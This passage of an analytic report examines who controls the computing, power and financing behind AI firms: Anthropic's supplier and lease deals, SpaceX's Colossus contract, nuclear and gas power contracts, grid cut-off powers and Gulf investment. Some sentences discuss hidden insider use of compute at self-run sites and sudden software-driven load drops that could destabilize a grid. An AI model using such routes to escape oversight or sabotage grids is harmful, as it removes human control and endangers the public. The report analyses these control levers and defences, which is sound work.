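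Anthropic's directors have more latitude than Alphabet's because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. They must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An expensive project with no return would be easier to defend in court if it plausibly served that purpose. Anthropic already takes on large expenses without a commercial return. In the third quarter it recorded $2.0 billion of charges for a program that matches donations. But those charges were not cash, and investors who paid $83 a share in November would notice a $50 billion transfer in the next quarterly accounts.

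### Suppliers as shareholders and lenders

Google, Amazon and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing capacity, buy its models and compete with it. Google, Amazon and Broadcom have also promised it more money. Broadcom makes chips and leases equipment to Anthropic.

| Supplier | Shares bought in spring 2026 ($ billion) | Further financing ($ billion) | What releases it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
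| Google | 10 | Up to 20 | Revenue targets, and conditions under other computing contracts |
| Amazon | 5 | Up to 15 | Amazon's capacity for Anthropic reaching set levels, $5 billion at a time |
| Broadcom | None | Up to 42 | Rent falling due on Broadcom's equipment |

The further financing adds up to $77 billion, but Anthropic could divert very little of it to other uses. Anthropic can never receive Broadcom's $42 billion as cash. Each quarter an Anthropic subsidiary owes rent on the equipment, and it can give Broadcom a note, a formal promise to pay later, instead of cash. The notes carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way and left the note unpaid for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion. For notes issued during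 a "Breach Period", the rate rises to 13 percent, and the same debt would grow to $1.90 billion.

Amazon's money arrives as its data centers come online, which is also when Anthropic's bills from Amazon go up. Google can defer its funding if Anthropic misses the revenue targets. Anthropic says it has exceeded them in the past, but it would need the money most in a year when it missed them. The available sum is also up to $10 billion smaller if Google used its option to buy shares alongside the public listing.

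Amazon also has a right of set-off. It holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans to Anthropic and owes Anthropic money under commercial agreements. When the loans fall due, Amazon can choose to keep what it owes and count it toward repayment. If Anthropic were in trouble and Amazon owed it $2 billion, Amazon could keep that money and reduce the loan by the same amount, leaving other creditors to share Anthropic's remaining assets.

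The loans exist because converting them into shares would have taken Amazon above its limit of 12 percent of the company. Google's limit is 14.99 percent. Each investor can waive its own limit, so these caps can do little to protect Anthropic's independence. The voting rules protect it more, because strategic partners mainly hold nonvoting shares, and the founders' special share would outvote everyone else on most questions even if the partners could vote.

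Suppliers therefore have much more influence over Anthropic through their contracts than through their shares. Forlini reports a warning in the prospectus that suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's and may learn enough about its business to inform their own strategies. A supplier that wanted to slow Anthropic down could deliver new capacity late. A long enough delay would breach the contract, but Anthropic could hardly replace a few gigawatts of data centers during the dispute.

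### What Anthropic would control under Anthropic Direct

Under a program it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and puts them in buildings that other companies, including Fluidstack, develop and operate for it. The first such data center opened in 2026. Anthropic expects the program to account for a growing share of its spending on computing. Rent on the equipment comes to $125.2 billion over five-year leases, before interest, according to Forlini.

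Anthropic would own very little of this computing capacity. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, less than Amazon spends in a day. It commits to the building early and to the chips later, which is cheaper at first and lets it choose among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips when the site is ready. Global Data Center Hub compares this to a store chain signing a 20-year lease before the mall is built. The developer then uses that lease to get a bank loan.

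One such landlord is TeraWulf, a bitcoin-mining company that has moved into AI. Anthropic has a 20-year lease with TeraWulf for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, due for delivery across 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The chips in a building like this may last five or six years, so Anthropic will owe rent and power payments long after it has replaced them.

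The chips may belong to a company that exists only to lease them. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes one that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging in mid-2026. It would borrow about $36 billion, buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. The debt would be split into three classes of about $6 billion, $25 billion and $4.5 billion, and Broadcom would cover part of the loss on the safer classes if the chips lost too much value. At the time, nobody had confirmed that the deal had closed.

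In such an arrangement, the leasing company repays its lenders with Anthropic's rent. If Anthropic stopped paying, the company could normally take back the chips and rent them to someone else. Broadcom's promise would serve much the same purpose as Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus.

A Direct site would give Anthropic more day-to-day control than renting from Amazon, a competitor that runs the machines and can suspend access in software. At a Direct site, Anthropic's own staff would presumably run the software on the chips, and the landlords and operators would have no models of their own to favor. An operator could still cut the power or the network connection, and a government could order it to. But someone inside Anthropic who wanted to use computers without an outsider noticing could do so more easily at a Direct site than in Amazon's cloud.

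### How Colossus changed hands

Elon Musk's xAI built the first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 to train its own model, Grok, after deciding not to wait for the Abilene site that OpenAI later took. xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026, and at the start of May the merged company announced that Anthropic, a direct rival, would rent computing capacity there.

SpaceX disclosed the terms on May 20 in its filing for a stock market listing. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while the capacity came into service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Going by that schedule, the site switched from Grok to Claude within about two months of the announcement. Nobody had to build anything, because Anthropic already ran Claude on Nvidia chips.

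SpaceX had technical reasons to rent out the site. Citing Bloomberg, Constantin (2026) writes in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX's engineers had trouble with latency (delays in sending data) when they tried to link Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. The site also had an aging network and a mixture of Nvidia chip generations, whereas SpaceX's newer buildings have uniform chips. Training one large model requires thousands of chips to work in step, so slow links and unequal chips waste time. These problems matter less for answering customers' questions, since a small group of chips can handle each request.

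Anthropic was meanwhile short of capacity and had tightened its subscribers' limits at peak hours. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, considers three explanations for the deal: a real shortage of computing, a genuine SpaceX advantage in building data centers, and a wish to show more revenue before the listing. He thinks all three probably played a part. (A REIT is a company that owns property and lives on the rent.)

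Further deals with SpaceX up to October raised Anthropic's monthly payment from $1.25 billion to the planned $3.1 billion. Google also agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029. SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, overtaking its Starlink satellite business, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*.

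### Debt and chip leases on SpaceX's hardware

SpaceX owns the Colossus business, but lenders have claims on some of the hardware. A SpaceX subsidiary, CTC Property, leased AI equipment from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director. The lease counts as a loan for accounting purposes. SpaceX owed $13.3 billion under it on June 30, three times as much as six months earlier, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The implied interest rate is nearly 10 percent or more, compared with about 6 percent on the notes SpaceX sold in June.

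The filing does not name the site, but xAI bought its Memphis land through CTC Property, so much of the equipment is probably at one of the Colossus buildings. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that xAI was raising about $20 billion through a special-purpose company that would buy Nvidia chips for Colossus 2 and rent them to xAI. If the Valor lease is that deal, Colossus 1 may have little debt on it.

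SpaceX then arranged a much larger lease. *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players* (Miller, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced commitments for about $40 billion in chip financing, which it called the largest of its kind. The lease it signed on December 1 covers up to $51.3 billion of chips and related equipment, according to *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). A company managed by an Apollo affiliate will buy the equipment in batches and rent it to SpaceX.

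Say a batch costs $1 billion. SpaceX pays 15 percent, or $150 million, before the leasing company buys it. The leasing company finances the other $850 million. Each quarter SpaceX pays back one-nineteenth of that, about $45 million, plus interest at roughly 8.28 percent a year. The interest starts at about $18 million a quarter and falls as the balance does. After 19 quarters, or four years and nine months, SpaceX has covered the full cost.

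If all the equipment arrived at once, SpaceX would owe the Apollo company about $3.2 billion in rent in the first quarter. Anthropic and Google together would be paying SpaceX about $12 billion a quarter by then, which looks like enough to cover the rent easily as long as they stay. Both can leave on 90 days' notice, while SpaceX will owe the Apollo company for almost five years. Oracle, by contrast, has a contract of about five years with OpenAI to help cover the cost of its chips.

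Credit rating agencies have noticed how much depends on SpaceX's ability to stop spending. S&P expects its capital spending to total $495 billion from 2026 through 2028 and treats about half as discretionary, Cape Fear Advisors reports. Every chip lease turns some of that discretionary spending into a fixed obligation. But SpaceX's quarterly report shows a cushion of $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, about twice what it held at the start of the year.

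None of this debt seems to have slowed the change at Colossus. SpaceX already owed Valor billions when it took Anthropic as a tenant, and there is no sign that Valor objected. Lenders mostly want the money to keep coming, and a tenant paying $1.25 billion a month probably reassured Valor. It might object if SpaceX wanted to replace a paying tenant with a use that earned nothing.

### What 90 days' notice means for each side

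SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it had "negotiated for a termination provision" with 90 days' notice in its agreements with Anthropic. The current agreements are firm until January and March 2027, so the earliest either company could end them is between about April and the end of June 2027.

Losing SpaceX's capacity would be serious for Anthropic. The capacity costs $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, whereas Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on all its computing in the second quarter of 2026. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's machines would cost $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, reconfiguration and slower service. Later deals more than doubled the rent, so the cost would now be higher. Finding free chips may be harder than paying for the move. Anthropic has software that shifts work between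 different suppliers' chips, but only to chips that are free, and it has said that demand consistently exceeds the computing it has.

SpaceX has about as much to lose. Anthropic's rent at full capacity would be more than SpaceX's entire AI revenue in the third quarter. If Musk took the machines back, SpaceX would lose over $37 billion a year and get back Colossus 1, a site its own engineers had struggled to use. It would probably find another tenant in a shortage.

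Musk might end Anthropic's contract for reasons that are not commercial. He controls SpaceX and runs a competing model developer, and he does not have to give a reason for ending the contract. If Grok improved enough to need the chips, or if he fell out with Anthropic's founders, he could give notice in April 2027 and take back the capacity in July without a lawsuit or a vote of SpaceX's shareholders. He could also break the contract and cut off Anthropic's access the same day. Anthropic could then sue for damages, but a court would be unlikely to restore that access before Anthropic's customers had left.

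SpaceX can redeploy Colossus more easily than most owners can redeploy holdings of this size. It has already changed the use of Colossus once, in about two months, and kept the right to do so again. When Google, Amazon and Microsoft signed with Anthropic, they gave up that right for most of a decade in exchange for $276 billion of guaranteed payments. They could still turn off the machines Anthropic rents from them, but they would break their contracts and lose the income.

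## Nuclear and gas power deals: what the buyer controls

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, but data centers can't run without it, and AI firms own very few of the power plants that supply them. At full load, the Abilene campus would use about 10.5 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, which would cost about $630 million at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, compared with $31 billion to $55 billion for its buildings and chips. SpaceX has to give Anthropic 90 days' notice before it takes back Colossus, but the chips there would stop as soon as the electricity and the backup supply ran out.

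### Data centers' electricity use beside that of countries

The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centers used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. In April 2026 it projected about 950 TWh for 2030 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*).

| Electricity use | TWh | Year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-focused data centers | About 155 | 2025 |
| All data centers | 485 | 2025 |
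| Germany | 526 | 2025 |
| All data centers (projection) | About 950 | 2030 |
| Africa | About 960 | 2024 |
| United States | 4,536 | 2025 |
| China | 10,573 | 2025 |
| World | 31,779 | 2025 |

The German figure comes from Bayern Innovativ's *What impact does AI have on electricity consumption?* (2026). The totals for the United States, China and the world come from Switchgear Magazine, which reports data compiled by the energy research group Ember. The African figure is 3.1 percent of world demand, the share given in Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2025* (2025).

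Data centers use a little less electricity than Germany, and by 2030 they may use about as much as the whole of Africa did in 2024. Bayern Innovativ cites a much higher estimate from the Statistical Review of World Energy, nearly 788 TWh in 2025, which would put data centers well ahead of Germany. The two estimates probably rest on different definitions of a data center. By either estimate, data centers use less than a fifth as much electricity as the United States.

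AI-focused data centers used about a third of this electricity in 2025, or roughly 155 TWh, which is somewhat more than Sweden uses. This estimate is derived from Jones (2026), *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, which reports that their use should triple to 465 TWh by 2030. The category is a rough stand-in for AI, since ordinary data centers also run some AI.

Google's data centers used 30.8 TWh of electricity in 2024, according to its environmental report, slightly less than Ireland. That figure includes search and YouTube as well as AI. Ireland's government can also ration electricity by law, a power Google doesn't have as a customer.

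Firms have signed for much more power than they use. AI-focused data centers drew about 18 gigawatts on average in 2025. By April 2026, data center operators had conditional agreements for 45 gigawatts from small modular reactors, up from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024. These are nuclear plants that developers hope to build in factories. Hardly any exist, and "conditional" generally means the buyer owes nothing if the developer never builds. Gas plants planned at American data centers are only a little further along. Satellite images show land clearing or construction at about one in five, according to the IEA.

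### Microsoft and Three Mile Island

An accident in 1979 permanently closed the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The first reactor ran until 2019, when its owner shut it because it could not compete on price. In September 2024 the owner, Constellation, announced that it would restart the reactor as the Crane Clean Energy Center and sell the energy to Microsoft for 20 years. The reactor's capacity is about 835 megawatts, roughly two thirds of what Abilene would draw at full load.

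Constellation owns the plant and will operate it. Microsoft is buying the energy as part of its goal to match the power its data centers use with carbon-free energy, according to Constellation. The data centers are in the territory of PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. The reactor feeds the same grid the data centers draw from, and Microsoft does the matching in its accounts by comparing the total supplied with the total used. Microsoft's servers would therefore keep running on electricity from other plants if the reactor broke down. The reactor would also keep running if Microsoft shut its servers, and Microsoft would presumably resell the energy.

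Neither company has published the price. Business Standard cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies of $110 to $115 per megawatt-hour, fixed for 20 years. If the reactor runs 93 percent of the time, as Constellation's fleet did in the second quarter of 2026, it will produce about 6.8 TWh a year. At the lower price, Microsoft will pay around $750 million a year for that power, which is less than two days of its planned capital spending for 2026. It would be overpaying by about $340 million a year if the market price were $60 per megawatt-hour, and saving about $270 million if it were $150. Constellation gives up the extra revenue it could earn when market prices are high in exchange for a predictable income.

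A reactor needs a license from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to operate. Once the owner certifies that it has permanently stopped the reactor and removed the fuel, the license no longer authorizes operation, according to *Returning the Crane Clean Energy Center to an Operating License Basis* by Moore, who leads Constellation's licensing work for the Crane restart. Constellation has asked the NRC for an exemption and three license amendments. These would let the reactor run until April 19, 2034, the old expiry date, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). In September 2026 the NRC found that the restart would have no significant environmental impact, but it had not yet ruled on the requests.

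The license Constellation is asking for would cover only about a third of a 20-year contract running from late 2027 to late 2047. Constellation plans to seek a license extension to 2054.

The federal government lent $1 billion to Constellation, not Microsoft, in November 2025. Power Magazine's *Constellation Races to Revive Crane Nuclear Plant Amid Tight Timelines, Market Shifts* puts the cost of restoring the Crane nuclear plant at $1.6 billion. Constellation's full credit backs the loan, according to the US Department of Energy's *EDF Project*, so Constellation would owe the money even if the reactor never ran.

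Constellation first aimed to restart the Three Mile Island reactor in 2028 and now expects to do so in the second half of 2027 (Nuclear News, *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*, 2026). Nuclear material should reach the site by the end of 2026 and stay in storage until the NRC approves the restart (Wilkie, *Three Mile Island reactor restart progresses through environmental review, public comments*, 2026).

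The schedule could easily slip. No commercial reactor is known to have generated power again after its owner began decommissioning it, according to the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). The Palisades plant in Michigan has come closest. Its owner, Holtec, began loading fuel in August 2026 but paused when a fuel assembly tilted out of position.

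The grid operator, PJM, agreed to reconnect the reactor from 2027 but said it might not finish the lines needed to carry the reactor's full output until after 2030. Constellation therefore sought to transfer 760 megawatts of grid rights from Eddystone, another of its Pennsylvania plants. It had planned to close two units there in 2025, but Energy Secretary Chris Wright kept them open with emergency orders. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, let Constellation transfer the rights while the old units kept running, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

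Microsoft could probably resell its rights to the energy within days, if the contract allows it. It could not send the reactor's electricity to a particular building, increase the reactor's output or shut it down. It has bought a fixed price and a claim to carbon-free energy, and it has helped bring more power onto a grid it depends on.

### The other nuclear deals

Most of the other large nuclear deals also leave a power company in charge of the plant. The terms of the deals with Talen, NextEra, Vistra, TerraPower and Oklo, and of Meta's contract at Clinton, come from the companies' announcements. *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (Walton, 2026) covers the two contracts Constellation signed with Google and Amazon in autumn 2026.

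| Buyer and seller | Plant | Megawatts | Term | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, Constellation | Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 | 20 years | Restart due in the second half of 2027 |
| Amazon, Talen | Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | 1,920 | Until 2042 | Plant running; full volume due by 2032 |
| Amazon, Constellation | Calvert Cliffs, Maryland | 190 | 20 years | Expansion of a running plant |
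| Google, NextEra | Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 (whole plant) | 25 years | Restart due in early 2029 |
| Google, Constellation | Existing plants in PJM | 890 | 20 years | Upgrades still to come |
| Meta, Constellation | Clinton, Illinois | 1,121 | 20 years | Plant running; contract starts in June 2027 |
| Meta, Vistra | Three plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania | 2,609 | 20 years | 2,176 MW from running plants; upgrades to follow |
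| Meta, TerraPower | Up to eight new reactors | Up to 2,800 | Development agreement | Unbuilt; first power in 2032 at the earliest |
| Meta, Oklo | New reactors in Pike County, Ohio | Up to 1,200 | Prepayment for power | Unbuilt; first power in 2030 at the earliest |

The deals in the table total about 12.2 gigawatts. About 5.2 gigawatts comes from reactors that were already running when the firms signed, and the remaining 7 gigawatts was not yet available.

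A contract with a running plant adds no electricity to the grid, though it may keep the plant from closing. In Illinois, Meta's payments will replace a state subsidy that kept the Clinton plant open. Jefferies estimates Meta's price there at about $70 per megawatt-hour according to Utility Dive, and about $80 according to Energy Connects' *Meta's Deal for Nuclear Power Is Likely Cheaper Than Microsoft's, Jefferies Says*. Both figures are well below the estimate for Microsoft, probably because Constellation does not have to rebuild Clinton first.

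Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, defends selling existing output to data centers by arguing that they cannot wait for new plants. Nuclear News reports that existing generation will supply all but 30 of the roughly 920 megawatts in the long-term contracts Constellation signed in the second quarter of 2026. The buyers included the retailer Walmart, so AI firms have competition for this power.

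Duane Arnold closed in 2020 after a storm damaged it. NextEra owns it, and a local cooperative will buy the output that Google does not take. Federal loans for the three American restarts total up to $4.4 billion, according to the Associated Press. Palisades received $1.5 billion of that and Crane $1 billion, which leaves up to about $1.9 billion for Duane Arnold.

Meta carries more risk with TerraPower and Oklo, because it is paying toward reactors that neither company has yet built commercially. The engineering company Bechtel withdrew from a TerraPower project in September, World Nuclear News reported. Meta will have first rights to several gigawatts if the reactors work, but if they fail, it will have spent some money and still need another source of power. For now, its data centers use the grid or gas.

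### Gas turbines at Colossus and Abilene

In 2024 xAI brought gas turbines to Memphis on trailers because the local grid could not supply Colossus fast enough. By spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, had counted 35 of them from the air, with a total capacity of about 420 megawatts and no air pollution permit. xAI maintained that turbines on site for less than a year did not need one. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines totaling 247 megawatts, valid until January 2027. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had already given notice that it intended to sue.

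xAI did much the same just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency made clear that large turbines need permits even when they are temporary. Mississippi's regulators approved 41 turbines in March, and the NAACP sued over the ones xAI had already been running.

xAI ran turbines in Memphis for about a year before it had any permit, and no authority shut them down. During that year it built one of the largest AI data centers in the world. The fines and lawsuits may still prove expensive, but the case shows that an air permit is a weak check on a company that wants to build quickly, at least where local officials want the investment.

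xAI did not want to live on turbines alone, however. It also obtained 150 megawatts for Memphis from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility that the federal government owns, and asked for more. Anthropic now depends on these arrangements without having made any of them.

Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, received a state permit for a gas plant of about 360 megawatts. If the grid connection failed, the plant could power less than a third of the campus. OpenAI owns neither the gas plant nor the grid connection.

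### Google's purchase of Intersect

Alphabet is the only firm here to have bought a whole power developer. In December 2025 it agreed to buy Intersect, which builds solar farms, batteries and gas plants beside data centers, for $4.75 billion in cash and to take on debt. The purchase has since closed, giving Alphabet a team of developers and several gigawatts of projects in development or under construction, including a site in Haskell County, Texas. Other investors kept Intersect's operating plants in Texas and its California business.

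Owning the developer lets Alphabet choose where to build, how large the plant should be and which building gets the power first. Under a power purchase agreement, the seller makes most of those choices. But Alphabet bought mostly unfinished projects, which still need equipment, permits and usually a grid connection. The purchase price was about nine days of Alphabet's 2026 capital spending, so a lack of money was probably not why it didn't own power plants earlier.

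### Why gas on site gives more independence

| | Microsoft's contract for Crane | Gas turbines beside a data center |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who owns the plant | Constellation | The AI firm, the site's developer or a rental company |
| Who has a prior claim | Constellation's lenders on its income; Microsoft on the energy | Lenders or the rental company |
| Who could stop a change of use | Constellation, the NRC and PJM | The gas supplier, the air regulator and the plant's owner |
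| How fast the firm could redirect the power | Days on paper, but not physically | Minutes, to other machines on the site |

A firm with turbines next to its data center can keep its chips running when the grid operator cuts the connection. A power purchase agreement does not protect against this, because the energy arrives through the grid. The advantage of on-site turbines is largest when the firm owns them and employs their operators. At Colossus, however, the rental company Solaris Energy Infrastructure supplied many of the turbines, partly through a joint venture in which Solaris held just over half.

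A gigawatt of turbines burns roughly 200 million cubic feet of gas a day, too much to store on site for long, so the firm still depends on a pipeline that another company operates and a regulator oversees. Closing a valve on that pipeline would stop the data center only hours later than opening a circuit breaker would.

A site without a grid connection also needs spare turbines for breakdowns, maintenance and swings in demand. The IEA calculates that on-site gas plants need 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the load they serve, so a one-gigawatt data center needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, and three manufacturers (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi) make most of the large ones. Because turbines are so scarce, the agency doubts that building on site is reliably faster than waiting for the grid. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of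 on-site gas for data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, and finds that most data center operators still prefer a grid connection.

On-site plants are also hard to hide. Heat from the Memphis turbines showed up on a thermal camera, and satellite images can show a plant while it is still under construction.

### Who can cut the supply

Texas has gone furthest in specifying when data centers must give up grid power. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers new users of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must be ready to reduce their load when the state grid operator, ERCOT, orders utilities to disconnect customers to prevent a wider collapse. In an energy emergency, ERCOT can also require a large site to switch to its backup generators or reduce its load, after reasonable notice. The first Abilene buildings were running before the cutoff, so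 they may be exempt from part of the law, but the Stargate sites in Shackelford and Milam counties should be covered.

A utility can disconnect a site within minutes. Backup generators typically have fuel for a day or two, and many AI campuses have too few of them to run every chip. But ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, can use Senate Bill 6 only to deal with a shortage. The law gives it no power to punish a firm for what its chips are doing, and it could not find that out from the meter, which measures only electricity use.

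Federal emergency powers mostly affect the supply of electricity. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order power plants to run, and grid operators to connect or deliver power, during a war or an emergency such as a shortage. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it. Wright has repeatedly renewed the order for Eddystone.

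Ahead of a winter storm in January 2026, Wright used Section 202(c) to authorize ERCOT to call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites as a last resort. A firm that installs generators to protect itself from grid problems may therefore have to run them to support the grid. Section 202(c) much less clearly allows the government to cut off a particular customer, and Wright has not used it for that.

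The NRC has the most direct power of the three, since it can order a reactor to stop. In 1987 it shut Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania nuclear plant, after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed closed for about two years. If the NRC issued a similar order at Crane, Constellation would lose its income from the plant and Microsoft would lose its carbon-free energy, but no Microsoft server would lose power.

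### What happened when FERC blocked a deal

Amazon bought a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant from Talen in 2024. It planned to take power directly from the plant, bypassing the public grid. Talen and PJM asked FERC to let the campus draw 480 megawatts this way instead of 300. Other utilities objected that Amazon would still rely on the grid for backup, at other customers' expense. FERC refused in November 2024 by two votes to one, and refused again in April 2025.

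The supply of the 300 megawatts already allowed continued. In June 2025 Amazon and Talen replaced the arrangement with the 1,920-megawatt contract in the table, under which the power travels over the grid and is subject to the usual transmission charges. The new contract gives Amazon a claim on four times as much power as FERC had refused to approve, but less independence, because Amazon now relies on the grid operator to deliver power from the reactor to its servers.

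### Selling, withholding and weaponizing power

A firm with a power contract can often sell power it does not use. Google has had federal permission to sell wholesale electricity since 2010, and Meta applied for similar permission in 2025. In August 2023, Riot Platforms, a bitcoin miner in Texas, earned $31.7 million in credits for cutting its electricity use during a heat wave, more than the roughly $9 million worth of bitcoin it mined that month.

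AI firms have much less reason to switch off their chips and sell the power. At $2 an hour for each of the million H100-equivalents at Abilene, the computing is worth $2 million an hour. It uses about 1,200 megawatt-hours of electricity in that time, so the power would have to sell for nearly $1,700 per megawatt-hour to make switching off the chips worthwhile. Texas prices go that high for only a few hours in most years. Reselling contracted power is therefore a poor way for an insider to raise money for other plans.

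Withholding power from the public is harder still. Microsoft cannot tell Constellation to stop the reactor, and its 835 megawatts are only about half a percent of PJM's peak demand. An owner of many plants could do serious harm. During California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001, traders at the energy company Enron exploited the shortage to raise prices, and in one recorded call an Enron employee asked staff at a Las Vegas plant to find a reason to shut down. No AI firm owns generation on that scale. If one did, an energy secretary could order its plants to run under section 202(c), and FERC could fine it for market manipulation.

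The firms' demand for electricity may be a more serious danger than their supply. In July 2024, a power line fault in Northern Virginia led about 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost at once, which cut the load on the grid by 1,500 megawatts. A sudden drop like this leaves plants producing more power than customers are using, which can destabilize a grid just as too much demand can. Operators cut generation quickly enough to avoid a blackout, according to a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards.

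That was an accident, but someone who controlled enough chips could do it on purpose. ERCOT has estimated that a sudden loss of more than about 2,600 megawatts of demand could push the Texas grid outside its safe limits. OpenAI's three planned Texas sites would together draw 4,400 megawatts. The IEA notes that the power draw of AI data centers already swings by more than half their rated capacity within a second in normal work. A software command alone could therefore cause such a drop.

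Batteries and limits on how fast a site may change its load would weaken such an attack, and grid operators are introducing both for ordinary engineering reasons. A firm that attacked this way would also have to stop the chips that make it powerful, and would probably lose its grid connection afterward. In almost any dispute, its leaders would lose more than they gained. A saboteur or hacker is a more realistic worry, because they would not mind losing the data center.

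## Gulf sovereign investment: what the money buys and what it requires

Persian Gulf states own shares in AI firms and rent property to them, as well as regulating them. Their sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) hold shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the national security adviser controls a company that is building one of the largest data center campuses outside the United States.

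### What the funds hold

The Gulf's state funds manage about $5.7 trillion, according to The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper. They had around $3 trillion in 2021, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Gulf Still the Capital of Capital?*

Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate in the UAE, has the widest spread of AI holdings. Its fund Mubadala managed about $330 billion at the end of 2024. That year Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42 founded MGX to invest in AI. MGX is working toward more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs MGX and controls G42.

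Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) had a little over $900 billion at the end of 2024, about four fifths of it invested at home. In 2025 the fund set up Humain, which builds data centers and AI models. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) manages more than $580 billion, according to Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news site.

Zawya, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) and *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) report most of the stakes below. Court filings and company announcements report Mubadala's purchases and the price of Aligned.

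| Investor | Holding | When it invested | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MGX | OpenAI | Several rounds; co-led the $122 billion round in 2026 | Not public |
| MGX | Anthropic | Co-led the $30 billion round in February 2026, then joined the $65 billion round in May and the November listing | Not public; paper gain of about $20 billion |
| MGX | SpaceX, through xAI | xAI's $20 billion round in early 2026 | Not public |
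| MGX and partners | Aligned Data Centers | Agreed in 2025, since completed | About $40 billion for the whole company |
| Mubadala | Anthropic | March 2024, from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX | About $500 million |
| Mubadala | Crusoe, the developer at Abilene | October 2025 | Part of a $1.4 billion round |
| Humain | SpaceX, through xAI | February 2026 | $3 billion |
| QIA | Anthropic | September 2025, February and May 2026 | Not public |
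| QIA | SpaceX, through xAI | From December 2024 | Not public |

MGX measured its $20 billion gain at Anthropic's closing price on the first day of trading, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. MGX's stake is therefore probably a little over 1 percent. In February MGX was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). An investment of that size alone could not have produced the gain, because Anthropic's value rose less than fivefold afterward.

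MGX must have invested much more at other times or bought much earlier. The FTX shares would fit an earlier purchase, since Anthropic was worth under $20 billion when a Mubadala company bought them, but whether MGX ended up with them is not public. The shares carried no votes, and the $500 million paid for them went to FTX's creditors rather than Anthropic.

Hancock reports that Humain described itself as a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI. After xAI merged with SpaceX, Humain's $3 billion investment amounted to roughly 0.25 percent of the combined company.

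### The funds' money beside the firms' spending

Much of the $5.7 trillion is tied up in property, airlines and domestic projects. If all of it could be spent, it would cover nearly eight years of capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at the 2026 rate. Seven of the largest Gulf funds made $119 billion of new investments across all sectors in 2025, mostly in the United States, according to an estimate by the data firm Global SWF that the Council on Foreign Relations cites. That equals 29 percent of the four firms' capital spending that year, which was about $410 billion.

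MGX alone looks smaller still. Semafor reports that it aims to complete about $10 billion of deals a year. The four firms spend that much in five days, and they would spend the $49 billion raised by MGX's first fund in less than four weeks.

Gulf money matters little to Alphabet or Amazon because they can borrow $20 billion within a day. It matters more to companies that have to sell shares to cover their costs, chiefly OpenAI and, until its listing, Anthropic.

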